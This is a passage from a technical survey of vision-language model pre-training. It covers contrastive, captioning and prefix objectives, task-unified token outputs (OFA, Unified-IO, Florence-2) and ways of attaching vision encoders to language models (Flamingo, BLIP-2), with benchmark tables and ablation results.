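| + soft targets in fine-tuning | 92.65 | 80.30 | 80.50 | 74.54 |
| Same, with 14 million images instead of 4 million | 94.07 | 80.91 | 83.14 | 75.84 |

The contrastive loss helped most, adding about 2 to 3 points on every task. Soft targets added 0.7 points on VQA and only 0.15 on NLVR2. This comparison used the smaller collection, which has the same four sources as UNITER's. Soft targets could matter more on the larger collection of 14 million images, which includes much noisier web pairs, but Li and colleagues did not repeat the comparison there.

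For search, ALBEF compares image and text vectors to get a shortlist, then runs the fusion layers only on the shortlist. On Flickr30K, comparing vectors alone gave an average recall of 90.95. Re-ranking the top 128 images raised it to 93.99, and re-ranking 256 gave 93.95, so doubling the shortlist did not help. After fine-tuning, ALBEF ranked the right image first for 85.6% of captions, against 84.9% for ALIGN, which was trained on more than a billion pairs.

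Li and colleagues also report a "zero-shot" score of 82.8% on Flickr30K, after fine-tuning the model on COCO's captions. ALIGN scored 75.7% without training on either dataset.

Other tasks needed new parts. For VQA, the team added a six-layer decoder that generates the answer, but restricted it to the standard answer list. For NLVR2, they duplicated the fusion layers to handle two images and added a round of pre-training in which the model had to assign a text to one of two images or to neither. Without that round, the NLVR2 score fell from 83.14 to 80.45.

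### SimVLM: one objective, continuing the caption

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *SimVLM*, removed most of this machinery. Their model has one objective, which they call prefix language modelling. The software cuts each caption at a random point. The image and the words before the cut form the prefix, and the network writes the rest. For "A man is jumping over a fire hydrant", cut after the third word, the loss is

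loss = −[log P("jumping" | image, "A man is") + log P("over" | image, "A man is jumping") + …]

In SimVLM, patches and words within the prefix attend to each other in both directions, as in a network that fills in hidden words. Each word after the prefix attends only to what came before it, as in a network that generates text. SimVLM gets both abilities from one training objective, whereas Zhou and colleagues alternated between two in 2019.

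The image-text pairs come from ALIGN and have had little cleaning. Each batch mixes 4,096 pairs with 512 plain-text documents, and the model trains on both with the same objective. In tests on a small version, pre-training on text alone did not improve the VQA score (49.23, against 49.70 with no pre-training), while leaving the text out lowered the score from 67.43 to 65.25. Using a tenth of the web pairs lowered it only to 66.71. Using Conceptual Captions instead, with about 3 million pairs, gave 63.32.

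After fine-tuning for each task, the largest SimVLM scored 80.34 on VQA, compared with 76.60 for VinVL, the best of the detector-based models. It also led on NLVR2 (85.15 against 83.98) and on COCO captioning (143.3 against 140.9). So a large, noisy collection of image-text pairs could replace both the detector and the special objectives, at least with 512 of Google's TPU chips for training.

Writing answers instead of choosing them also helped with the unusual questions that earlier models had failed on. On VQA questions whose best answer is outside the standard list, SimVLM scored 30.3 when it wrote its answer and 17.5 when it picked from the list. Its overall scores were almost the same, at 77.0 and 77.2 respectively.

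The results without fine-tuning are mixed:

- **Captioning.** On COCO, SimVLM's captions scored 32.2. After fine-tuning on 1% of COCO's training data, which Wang and colleagues call few-shot, they scored 131.3. The model could evidently recognise what was in the pictures but did not write in COCO's style. On NoCaps, a test with many objects that COCO's captions rarely mention, it scored 101.4 with no fine-tuning, ahead of VinVL's 94.3. The distance between 32.2 and 101.4 is hard to explain, since people wrote the reference captions for both.
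- **Question answering.** The pre-trained model could complete a sentence about a picture but did not give meaningful answers to real questions. Wang and colleagues blame the short, noisy web text. After 50,000 more training steps on Wikipedia images and text, it gave relevant answers in the examples they show, but they report no score.
- **Learning from text alone.** They fine-tuned SimVLM to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then replaced the first sentence with a photograph. Accuracy on SNLI-VE was 67% to 74%, depending on the text dataset, and about 34% with the image hidden, which is close to guessing. A fully trained copy reached 86.3%.

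SimVLM produces no separate text vector to compare with an image's, so it did not solve the search problem.

### CoCa: a decoder in two halves

*CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) splits the text decoder in half. The first half produces a text vector without using the image, so that the vector can be compared with any image. The second half uses detailed image information to write a caption.

1. An image transformer turns the picture into a sequence of vectors.
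2. In the lower half of the decoder, each word of the caption attends only to the words before it. An extra token at the end of the caption collects the whole text, and its output at the halfway point is the text vector.
3. In the upper half, the words also attend to the image, and the network predicts each next word.

The contrastive loss uses one vector that summarises the picture, while the captioning loss uses 256 vectors. When Yu and colleagues gave the captioning part a single vector, the VQA score of a small version of the model fell from 69.0 to 64.4. Questions often concern one part of a picture, and a single summary vector loses much of that detail.

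The joint loss is

loss = 1 × contrastive loss + 2 × captioning loss

where the captioning loss is the sum of −log P(next word | image, earlier words) over the caption. The two losses share a single forward pass because no word is hidden. The whole caption enters at once, and no word can attend to later words, so the network makes all its next-word predictions together. The lower half has not used the image, so its output is valid for the contrastive loss, and the same output feeds the upper half. ALBEF needs two passes for each pair, one with the intact caption and one with hidden words.

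Yu and colleagues measured what each loss contributed by training the small version without it.

| Training | Zero-shot ImageNet | VQA after fine-tuning | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 70.7 | 59.2 | 1.00 |
| Captioning loss only | not possible | 68.9 | 1.17 |
| Both | 71.6 | 69.0 | 1.18 |

The contrastive-only model has no layers that combine image and text, so it needed extra ones for VQA. Captioning accounts for nearly all of the VQA score. Adding the contrastive loss changed that score by only 0.1 points, and captioning likewise did little to improve performance on the contrastive objective's task. Using both objectives is mainly useful because one model can then do both jobs, for about 1% more computation than captioning alone.

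The full CoCa has 2.1 billion parameters and trained for about five days on 2,048 TPU chips. Half of each batch came from ALIGN's web pairs and half from JFT-3B, Google's internal set of about 3 billion labelled images, with the labels turned into text such as "a photo of the cat, animal". CoCa's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 86.3%, about ten points above CLIP's. The captioning loss can explain little of this lead, since it added only 0.9 points in the small version. The size of the model and the labelled images are more likely causes. The team used no ImageNet examples, but they had trained the model on billions of images with class names.

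### Other mixtures of objectives

Other models from these months combined objectives differently. *BLIP* (2022) also understands and writes text with one network. Its main addition is to write new captions for web images and remove captions that fit badly. *FLAVA* (2021) adds the prediction of hidden parts of images and texts to the contrastive loss, and *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) reports that FLAVA did well on 35 tasks after training on 70 million public pairs. BEiT-3, from *Image as a Foreign Language* (2022), drops the contrastive loss and predicts hidden parts of images, texts and pairs, treating images as text in another language.

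### Unchanged weights or a copy per task

Each of these papers presents a single pre-trained model, but most of the answering and captioning scores come from separate copies fine-tuned for each task. The table groups the results by what each team trained after pre-training. The retrieval score is the share of Flickr30K captions for which the model ranked the right image first.

| Task | Weights unchanged | Image encoder frozen, new output layers trained | Copy fine-tuned for the task |
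|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | CoCa 86.3 | CoCa 90.6, SimVLM 83.6 | CoCa 91.0 |
| Actions in video (Kinetics-400) | | CoCa 88.0 | CoCa 88.9 |
| Image retrieval | CoCa 80.4 | | ALBEF 85.6 |
| COCO captioning (CIDEr) | SimVLM 32.2 | | SimVLM 143.3, CoCa 143.6 |
| VQA | SimVLM, no useful answers | | ALBEF 76.0, SimVLM 80.3, CoCa 82.3 |
| NLVR2 | | | ALBEF 83.1, SimVLM 85.2, CoCa 87.0 |

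Without fine-tuning, CoCa classified and retrieved images better than CLIP or ALIGN. With its encoder frozen, it scored within a percentage point of the fully fine-tuned model on image classification and video recognition, so several tasks could share one encoder and its computation. The video result came even though CoCa had been pretrained only on still images.

For question answering, captioning and reasoning over pairs, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned CoCa on each dataset. For VQA they trained a classifier on top of the decoder, so the record-setting model chose its answers from a list, although it could generate text. In 2022 one set of pre-trained weights could be the starting point for every task in the table, but no single set of weights worked well for all of them.

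### Is the contrastive loss still needed?

In CoCa's small-scale test, captioning alone did as well on VQA as captioning plus the contrastive loss. This result matters more now than in 2022, because many current systems use only the image encoder from such a model and connect it to a large language model. If captioning alone trains the encoder equally well, the contrastive loss and the text encoder are unnecessary for this use.

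*Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) compared captioning with contrastive training. An encoder trained only by captioning nearly matched the paper's contrastive model on ImageNet (79.0 against 79.1 to 79.5) and beat it on VQA v2 (64.6 against about 57) and COCO captioning (119.7 against 110.6).

Later words in a caption are often easy to guess from the earlier ones, a known weakness of captioning that Feng, Wei and Owens (2025) describe in *Masked Diffusion Captioning for Visual Feature Learning*. After "A man is jumping over a fire", a language model hardly needs the photograph to write "hydrant", so that word teaches the image encoder little. For three quarters of its training, the 2023 paper's second model, CapPa, predicts all the words at once with the whole caption hidden. Feng and colleagues instead hide a random share of the words each time. At modest scale, their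 encoders were competitive with captioning and contrastive encoders at recognising images.

In the largest recent tests, training with captioning alone took less time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenVision 2*, took an encoder trained with both contrastive and captioning losses, removed the contrastive loss and the text encoder, and trained it again. Training a mid-sized version took 57 hours instead of 83. Inside a language model that accepts images, the new encoder scored 68.9 against the original's 68.3 on questions about text in photographs, and 73.4 against 73.3 on a general test. It did worse on charts, scoring 62.3 against 68.0, though a larger version showed no such drop.

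Caption quality mattered a great deal. In a smaller test, captioning with original web text gave 51.8 on the text-reading questions, compared with 56.5 for machine-written captions. Machine-written captions had made little difference in Singh and colleagues' 2020 experiment, but the captioning model was much weaker then.

In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) removed the separate text decoder, so the image transformer predicts the caption. They report that their model matches or beats strong baselines after 8 billion training samples, while SigLIP 2 used 40 billion. The method's advantage is somewhat smaller than these counts suggest, because its captions were machine-written and the count leaves out the compute used to write them.

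Other groups are less convinced. *UltraViT* (2026) argues that caption-trained encoders had not yet shown notable gains over contrastive ones in large vision-language models. It attributes this to small text decoders, which are too weak to handle grammar on their own, so the image encoder has to learn it as well as vision. *UltraViT* instead uses a strong frozen language model as the decoder. *Perception Encoder* (2025) accepts that captioning transfers well to large vision-language models but argues that contrastive training alone can serve many tasks.

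Whether captioning or contrastive training works better may also depend on what the encoder has to describe. On chest X-rays, *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026) found captioning better when the text described the whole image and contrastive training better for single regions. Combining captioning for whole images with contrastive training for regions beat the reverse combination on word overlap with the reference answers, but lost to it on a measure of whether the clinical findings agreed.

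Most of these comparisons involve models that differ in several ways at once. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, avoided this by pre-training the same encoder with each objective, on the same images and with the same amount of computation. They then trained each encoder further together with a new language model. One more encoder had no pre-training and learned only in this joint stage. Every model in a column had the same total computation, including any pre-training. The question-answering scores are averages over four groups of benchmarks.

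| Pre-training of the encoder | ImageNet accuracy before joint training | Question answering, 1.7-billion-parameter language model | Question answering, 4-billion-parameter language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| Contrastive | 73.0 | 47.5 | 46.5 |
| Captioning | 72.0 | 48.3 | 46.6 |
| CapPa | 69.6 | 47.2 | not tested |
| Images only (Web-SSL) | 61.5 | 49.3 | 48.1 |

Captioning and contrastive training scored within a point of each other. The encoder pre-trained without text did best of the pre-trained ones, despite having the lowest ImageNet score, but the encoder with no pre-training did as well or better. With the larger language model, pre-training used about a quarter of the total budget, which explains part of the wide gap in the last column. But when Brown and colleagues left pre-training out of the budget, the best contrastive encoder still only roughly matched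 the one without pre-training (43.2 against 43.5).

This experiment is limited evidence about captioning because its encoders learned to caption from original web text and because it did not test image search. Original web text gave OpenVision 2 its worst results, so better captions might have given captioning a clearer lead. In the test closest to image search, SugarCrepe, the models chose between two captions for one image. The contrastive and captioning versions scored almost the same when the wrong caption replaced or swapped a detail (78.8% and 78.4%). A captioning model can rank images by how probable the query is as a caption for each one, but that is as slow as using a fusion encoder. Among the objectives in the table, only the contrastive one trains the text vector that fast search needs.

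## 2022: writing every task as a sequence of tokens

CoCa could search and generate text, but it could not output a box or a picture. Earlier models shared across tasks had a separate output layer for each kind of answer; *12-in-1* had six such layers. In 2022 two groups, one at Alibaba and one at the Allen Institute for AI, dropped the extra layers. A language model's last layer already gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary also has tokens for positions and pieces of a picture, that one layer can output the text "a red cup", the cup's location, or a picture of it.

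### A box in four tokens

The method for writing boxes as tokens came from object detection. *Pix2seq* (Chen, Saxena and colleagues, 2021), from Google, trained a network to list the objects in a photograph, using four tokens for the corner coordinates of each box and one for the object's class. The method divides the image's width and height into equal intervals, called bins, and replaces each coordinate with its bin number.

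In a 640 by 480 pixel photograph of a red cup, each coordinate falls into one of 1,000 bins, numbered from 0 to 999. The bin number is 1,000 × the coordinate / the length of the corresponding side, rounded down.

| Edge of the cup's box | Pixels | Calculation | Token | Pixels after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 205 | 1,000 × 205 / 640 = 320.3 | 320 | 205.1 |
| Top | 131 | 1,000 × 131 / 480 = 272.9 | 272 | 130.8 |
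| Right | 270 | 1,000 × 270 / 640 = 421.9 | 421 | 269.8 |
| Bottom | 222 | 1,000 × 222 / 480 = 462.5 | 462 | 222.0 |

The user gives the network the photograph and the instruction "Which region does the text 'the red cup' describe?", and it outputs the bin numbers 320, 272, 421, 462. The software converts each number to pixels by taking the middle of its bin. A bin is 0.64 pixels wide and 0.48 high, so rounding moves an edge by at most 0.32 pixels. The decoded box and the original have an intersection over union of 0.99.

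Training uses the same loss as captioning, so the loss for a wrong coordinate does not depend on its distance from the true edge. If the left edge is 320, the loss is the same whether the model puts all the probability on 321 or on 900. An ordinary detector instead predicts coordinates as continuous numbers, with a loss that grows with the distance.

On COCO object detection, Pix2seq reached an average precision of 43.0, against 42.0 for comparable versions of two specialised detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR. Its main fault was ending its list of objects before naming them all. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by adding false boxes to the training sequences and teaching the network to label them as noise. They could then make it produce longer lists without filling them with false detections.

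### A picture in 256 codes

A separately trained network, the VQ-GAN, turns a 256 by 256 pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid in which each cell holds the index of an entry in a learned codebook. The image becomes a sequence of 256 codes. To generate an image, the transformer outputs 256 codes, and the VQ-GAN's decoder converts them into pixels.

*Unified-IO* (Lu, Clark and colleagues, 2022) uses the same approach for tasks that need a value at every pixel. It represents a depth map as a grey image, and a map of surface normals (the directions in which surfaces face) as a colour image with one channel per axis. For segmentation, it gives each object a random colour, and the text input specifies which colour belongs to which class. The vocabulary has 32,152 text tokens, 1,000 location tokens and 16,384 image codes, or 49,536 in all.

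### OFA: one output layer, a copy per task

In *OFA*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) pre-trained a transformer of up to 930 million parameters on eight tasks at once. Every task has a fixed instruction, and all tasks share one output layer.

| Pre-training task | Instruction | Output | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | "What does the image describe?" | Caption | 15.25 million pairs, shared with matching |
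| Image-text matching | "Does the image describe …?" | Yes or no | As above |
| Question answering | The question itself | Answer | 2.92 million |
| Grounding | "Which region does the text … describe?" | Four location tokens | 3.20 million, shared with region captioning |
| Region captioning | "What does the region describe?" and a box | Description | As above |
| Detection | "What are the objects in the image?" | Boxes and labels | 3.00 million |
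| Image infilling | "What is the image in the middle part?" | Image codes | 36.27 million images |
| Text infilling | Text with gaps | The full text | 140 GB of text |

After fine-tuning, OFA scored 145.3 on COCO captioning and 82.0 on VQA, ahead of SimVLM's 143.3 and 80.3. On the grounding set RefCOCO+ it reached 87.9%, against 80.3% for the best earlier model in the comparison. OFA was pre-trained on about 20 million image-text pairs, compared with SimVLM's 1.8 billion. However, OFA's pairs were much closer to the test data, because they included the training sets of VQA v2, COCO captions and the RefCOCO family, from which Wang and colleagues had removed all validation and test images.

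For image generation on COCO, OFA reached an FID of 10.5, compared with 12.2 for GLIDE and 27.5 for DALL-E, both from OpenAI (lower is better). OFA was first fine-tuned on COCO for about 50 epochs, and CLIP then chose the best of the 24 images it generated for each caption. The score therefore reflects the fine-tuning and CLIP's selection as well as the pre-trained model.

The eight tasks did not all help one another. Wang and colleagues pre-trained a smaller OFA, leaving out one task at a time. Without detection, captioning fell from 135.6 to 133.3 and VQA from 76.0 to 75.4. Without image infilling, image generation got worse (FID rose from 20.8 to 23.2), but captioning and VQA improved slightly, to 136.3 and 76.3. Learning to generate image codes seems to take some capacity away from generating text.

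The scores above all come from separate copies of OFA, each fine-tuned for one task, so the tasks shared an output layer but not a single set of weights. For VQA, the team also restricted the generated answers to the usual 3,129, although this added only 0.17 points in a test. The base-size OFA judged 49% of SNLI-VE's statements correctly without fine-tuning and 89% with it. Wang and colleagues also found that slightly rewording an instruction could change the results drastically.

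### Unified-IO: one set of weights for 95 datasets

Lu and colleagues trained Unified-IO without fine-tuning. They gathered 95 datasets with 130 million examples, covering image generation, detection, human poses, depth, segmentation, classification, captioning, question answering and text-only tasks. The largest version of the model has 2.9 billion parameters. For half of its training, it filled in hidden text and image patches. For the other half, every batch mixed all the datasets. Within each group of tasks, they sampled datasets in proportion to the square root of their size so that large ones would not dominate. Even so, depth estimation supplied only 0.43% of the examples.

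Lu and colleagues then ran every test with the same weights. To see how the scores depended on the mix of training tasks, they retrained a smaller version with one group of tasks left out at a time. Most scores moved by a few points. Leaving out captioning raised question answering from 65.7 to 68.0, and leaving out the text-only tasks raised object categorisation from 50.3 to 56.1. The exception was pose estimation, which fell from 69.2 to 18.3 without image generation. The network then drew a standing figure whatever the person's posture, apparently without using the picture.

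### What GRIT counted as general

A few months earlier, Gupta, Marten and colleagues (2022), also at the Allen Institute, had built *GRIT*, a benchmark for this kind of model. Aniruddha Kembhavi worked on both projects. GRIT has seven tasks but leaves out captioning, because a picture has too many acceptable captions. (A training set for Microsoft's Kosmos-2 model is also called GRIT.)

- **Categorisation:** name the object in a given box, from a list.
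- **Localisation:** box every object of a named class. The score is the summed overlap of matched boxes, divided by the number of predicted boxes plus the number of missed objects. An extra box costs as much as a missed one.
- **Referring expressions:** the same task as grounding.
- **Question answering:** scored as in VQA.
- **Segmentation:** mark the pixels of a class, with the overlap measured along the outlines.
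- **Keypoints:** place 17 body joints on each person.
- **Surface normals:** give the direction of the surface at each pixel. The score is the share within 11.25 degrees of the truth.

A model's main score on each task is the average of its accuracy on images from familiar sources and its accuracy on images from new ones. GRIT also reports accuracy on objects new to the task, and on 385 images per task with blur, noise and other distortions. Distortion cut the localisation score of Mask R-CNN, a detection and segmentation specialist, from 47.4 to 20.6.

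In GRIT, "new" means new relative to a fixed list of permitted training data, which applies only to entrants in the Restricted track. Unified-IO competed in the Unrestricted track, where entrants may train on anything except the test material. Its training data included Open Images and NYU, two of the sources that GRIT treats as new. That explains why its accuracy fell little on new objects and even rose in localisation, from 65.6 to 74.4. The scores therefore reflect broad training data and are not evidence that the model transfers to unfamiliar sources.

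The table gives test-set scores. GPV-2, the successor to GPV-1, was the best earlier entry. The last column comes from *Unified-IO 2* (Lu, Clark and colleagues, 2023).

| Task | GPV-2 | Specialist | Unified-IO | Unified-IO 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorisation | 55.1 | | 60.8 | 75.2 |
| Localisation | 53.6 | 45.1 (Mask R-CNN) | 67.1 | 70.2 |
| Question answering | 63.2 | | 74.5 | 71.1 |
| Referring expressions | 52.1 | | 78.9 | 75.5 |
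| Segmentation | not supported | 26.2 (Mask R-CNN) | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| Keypoints | not supported | 70.6 (Mask R-CNN) | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| Surface normals | not supported | 50.5 (NLL-AngMF) | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Average | 32.0 | | 64.3 | 67.0 |

GRIT counted unsupported tasks as zero, so its average depended mostly on how many tasks a system supported. Unified-IO led GPV-2 by 32 points overall, but by 14 on the four tasks that GPV-2 supported (70.3 to 56.0). Entrants could use a separate model for each task, as long as they reported the total number of parameters. GRIT measured how many of seven known tasks a system could do and how well it did them on varied pictures, but it did not test unfamiliar tasks or reworded requests.

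When Lu and colleagues reworded the instructions, the model performed much worse, so users could not yet rely on their own phrasing. On referring expressions, it scored 78.9 with the instruction used in training, 65.6 with "Locate the …" and 41.5 with "Where is the …?" Removing the spaces around the quotation marks in the last version lowered the score to 0.1, probably because the words then split into different tokens.

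Unified-IO scored below specialist models on keypoints and surface normals. For keypoints, it had to find each person first and then the joints. For normals, part of the problem was the codebook. True maps converted into codes and back scored only 59.8 on one of the datasets, which limits what any model could achieve with those codes. The gaps were wider on some older benchmarks. Unified-IO scored 79.1% on ImageNet against CoCa's 91.0%, 77.9 on VQA against 82.3, and 122.3 on COCO captioning against OFA's 145.3. But the specialists in these comparisons had each been tuned for the one test.

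Unified-IO 2 has 7 billion parameters, was trained on over 120 datasets in its final stage, and adds audio, video and robot actions. Its average GRIT score is 2.7 points higher than the first Unified-IO's, though its scores on question answering and referring expressions are slightly lower. It represents an image with 1,024 codes instead of 256, yet its score on surface normals barely changed, so coarse codes were probably not the main obstacle for that task. Its depth estimation error rose from 0.385 to 0.623, and fine-tuning on depth alone reduced it only to 0.423.

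### Florence-2: better data for the same tokens

*Florence-2* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) kept the 1,000 location tokens but dropped image generation. It outputs boxes, four-cornered outlines around printed text and, for segmentation, polygons instead of image codes. Most of the work went into the training data, which has 5.4 billion annotations on 126 million images. Specialist models produced the initial labels, the team filtered them, and early versions of Florence-2 then corrected them over several rounds.

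Xiao and colleagues finished by training one model on a collection of public datasets for all the tasks together.

| | OFA, a copy per task | Unified-IO, one set of weights | Florence-2, one set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.93 billion per copy | 2.9 billion | 0.77 billion |
| VQA | 82.0 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| COCO captioning (CIDEr) | 145.3 | 122.3 | 143.3 |
| Grounding (RefCOCO) | 92.0 | | 93.4 |

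A single small model came within about 2 points of OFA's separate copies and beat them on grounding. On COCO detection, its average precision was 43.4, far below the 60.6 of UNINEXT, a model built on a specialised detector.

### Do tokens cost precision?

Sorting continuous positions into bins rarely causes serious rounding errors, although researchers have long objected that it must lose accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that 500 bins were enough for images 640 pixels long. With 1,000 bins, rounding begins to matter for tiny objects in very large images. In an image 4,000 pixels across, rounding can move each edge of a box by up to 2 pixels. In the worst case, the rounded box for an object 20 pixels wide and high has an overlap of only 0.64 with the true box.

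Grounding scores don't show how tightly boxes fit, because a box counts as correct with an overlap of 0.5. Detection scores are more informative because they are also reported at a stricter threshold of 0.75. From the looser threshold to the stricter one, Pix2seq's score fell 15.4 points (61.0 to 45.6) and that of the comparable Faster R-CNN fell 16.6 (62.1 to 45.5), so Pix2seq's boxes were about as tight. Unified-IO 2's score fell only 7.7 points (57.7 to 50.0). Its weakness was in crowded pictures, which suggests that it missed objects more than it misplaced them.

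The loss function is a more serious concern. Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* that it penalizes one-pixel errors disproportionately. They also point out that the network always sees correct earlier tokens in training, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes and may list the same object twice. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Rex-Omni, first trains on 22 million examples with the usual loss, then uses reinforcement learning, in which it writes whole answers and receives a reward based on how well the boxes fit. Without training on COCO, it achieved a higher F1 score there than the detectors DINO (with a ResNet-50) and Grounding DINO. F1 accounts for both wrong boxes and missed objects. This result answers much of the objection, though Florence-2 had trailed on a different metric, average precision.

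Other proposals change the tokens. *Grounding Everything in Tokens for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) ties each token to a square of the image instead of a position along one side, and gains 0.5 to 0.7 points on the three RefCOCO sets. Separate tokens for 323 and 324 have nothing in common, so the network must learn each of the 1,000 tokens from its own examples. *Hi-Token* (2026) instead writes every coordinate as three digits, using 60 token types and 12 tokens per box.

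### Coordinates in present models

Current vision-language models still write positions as numbers, but in different formats. Jiang and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL writes pixel positions digit by digit. According to *LookAnything* (2026), the Qwen3 series and GLM-5.3-Flash use a scale from 0 to 1,000, DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 0 to 999, and Google's Gemini models put the vertical coordinate first. Anyone comparing the models has to convert their answers to one format, because a correct box read on the wrong scale can count as a miss.

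*Think Before You Locate* (2026) checked for this on medical images by scoring the same Qwen3.5 answers both as pixel coordinates and on the 0 to 1,000 scale. The best average overlap was 13.3%, against 72.6% for a model trained on the task, so the format did not explain the failure.

The remaining drawback is the length of the output. Rex-Omni uses four tokens for a box, where digits and separators would take 15, but a crowded scene may have hundreds of boxes. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan et al., 2026) keeps the 1,000 location tokens in a 4-billion-parameter model built for grounding. When it writes one token at a time, the model averages 72.4% over 30 benchmarks, about the same as OpenAI's much more general GPT-6 Astra at 71.4%. A second version drafts blocks of 32 tokens in parallel and then checks them in order. It runs 4.5 times as fast but scores 0.74 points lower on COCO.

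Some systems no longer use the language model to generate object outlines. In *GenSeg-R1* (2026), Qwen3-VL writes a box and two points inside the object, and SAM 2, a frozen segmentation model, uses them to mark the object's pixels.

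## 2022 to 2026: attaching vision to a language model

Unified-IO handled the tasks in its 95 training datasets, as long as the user's wording stayed close to that used in training. Language models trained only on text were already much more flexible. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could translate a sentence or answer a question after a few examples in its prompt, because learning to predict the next word in large amounts of varied text had taught it many tasks. If such a model could take in a picture, it would only have to learn to get its facts from the picture, since it could already answer questions and write descriptions.

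Attaching vision to a language model means turning an image into vectors that the model's layers can use. Three designs from 2022 and 2023 do this in different ways, but all use a frozen, contrastively pre-trained vision encoder.

| | Flamingo (2022) | BLIP-2 (2023) | LLaVA (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | New layers inside the language model | A small transformer in front of it | One matrix in front of it |
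| Language model | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters, frozen | OPT or FlanT5, up to 11 billion, frozen | Vicuna, 13 billion, fine-tuned |
| What trains | 10.2 billion parameters | About 0.1 to 0.2 billion | The matrix, then also the language model |
| Image data | 43 million web pages, 2.1 billion image-text pairs, 27 million videos | 129 million images with captions | 595,000 pairs, then 158,000 instruction samples |

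### Flamingo: new layers in a frozen language model

At DeepMind, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, connected the language model Chinchilla to a vision encoder and froze both. Information from the picture reaches the text in three steps:

1. The vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors. For a video, it processes one frame per second.
2. A small transformer with 64 learned query vectors attends to the grid and outputs 64 vectors, whatever the size of the picture or the length of the video.
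3. New layers, placed between the frozen layers of the language model, let each word's vector attend to these 64 vectors.

Each new layer has a gate, which controls how much it changes the word vectors:

new word vector = old word vector + tanh(α) × output of the new layer

Training adjusts α, which starts at 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, the model initially behaves exactly like the text-only Chinchilla, and information from the picture enters as α moves away from 0. At α = 0.5, the gate passes 46% of the new layer's output. Without the gate, training became unstable and scores fell.

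In Flamingo, each word attends directly to only the picture just before it. Earlier pictures affect the word indirectly, through the language model's attention to earlier words. This lets Flamingo use 32 pictures in a prompt, although its training sequences held at most five.

Flamingo's training data include 43 million web pages with their pictures in the original positions. A page with several pictures, each followed by related text, has the same structure as a prompt that contains worked examples. To measure what these pages contributed, the DeepMind team trained a 3-billion-parameter Flamingo without them. Its average score on five benchmarks, as a percentage of the best published result, fell from 70.7% to 53.4%. Removing the ordinary image-text pairs instead lowered it to 60.9%.

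The Flamingo paper also tested whether to freeze the language model. Training it along with the new layers lowered the average score from 70.7% to 62.7%. Accuracy on OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, fell from 42.1 to 33.7, while video captioning stayed about the same (53.4 and 53.9). This suggests that the model gets its knowledge from text and loses some of it when trained on captions.

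### Thirty-two examples against the fine-tuned record

Alayrac and colleagues tested one set of Flamingo weights on 16 benchmarks, with 32 worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Fifteen of the benchmarks had a published record from a model fine-tuned on that task, and Flamingo beat six of those records.

| Benchmark | Task | Flamingo, 32 examples | Fine-tuned record | Training examples behind the record |
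|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flamingo ahead** | | | | |
| OK-VQA | Questions needing outside knowledge | 57.8 | 54.4 | 10,000 |
| MSVDQA | Questions about videos | 52.3 | 47.9 | 27,000 |
| Flickr30K | Captioning | 75.4 | 67.4 | 30,000 |
| iVQA | Questions about instructional videos | 45.3 | 35.4 | 6,000 |
| STAR | Multiple-choice questions about videos | 42.2 | 36.7 | 46,000 |
| NextQA | Questions about causes and order of events | 33.5 | 25.2 | 38,000 |
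| **Flamingo behind** | | | | |
| VQA v2 | Questions about photographs | 67.6 | 80.2 | 444,000 |
| COCO | Captioning | 113.8 | 143.3 | 500,000 |
| VATEX | Video captioning | 65.1 | 76.3 | 500,000 |
| VizWiz | Questions from blind people | 49.8 | 57.2 | 20,000 |
| MSRVTTQA | Questions about videos | 31.0 | 46.8 | 130,000 |
| YouCook2 | Captioning cooking videos | 86.8 | 138.7 | 10,000 |
| VisDial | Conversation about a picture | 55.6 | 75.2 | 123,000 |
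| TextVQA | Questions about text in photographs | 37.9 | 54.7 | 20,000 |
| HatefulMemes | Spotting hateful memes | 70.0 | 79.1 | 9,000 |

The sixteenth benchmark, RareAct, had no fine-tuned record to compare with. Flamingo fell short of the fine-tuned record on every benchmark with more than 100,000 training examples, so its six wins were all on benchmarks with less data for fine-tuning. The DeepMind team had used five of the benchmarks (COCO, OK-VQA, VQA v2, MSVDQA and VATEX) to make design decisions, which may have raised those scores a little, but four of the six wins were on the other benchmarks.

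More examples in the prompt usually helped. The COCO captioning score rose from 84.3 in the "zero-shot" setting to 103.2 with four examples and 113.8 with 32, but the VisDial score was the same with four examples as with 32. The "zero-shot" prompts still included two examples, with the pictures removed, to show the model the expected form of an answer.

The team then fine-tuned Flamingo on the nine benchmarks where it had fallen short of the best existing results, and it set new records on five of them, including VQA v2 (82.1). So the best scores still required a separate fine-tuned copy of the model for each task. Flamingo was also worse at classification than models like CLIP, whose training objective is much closer to that task.

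### BLIP-2: a small bridge between two frozen models

Flamingo has over 10 billion trainable parameters. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), from Salesforce, connected a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model with the Q-Former, a transformer of 188 million parameters. The Q-Former has 32 learned query vectors that attend to the encoder's output. One of the encoders in the paper produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers for each picture, and the Q-Former reduces these to 32 vectors of 768 numbers, less than a tenth as much data. To do well in training, the Q-Former must learn to keep the information relevant to the text.

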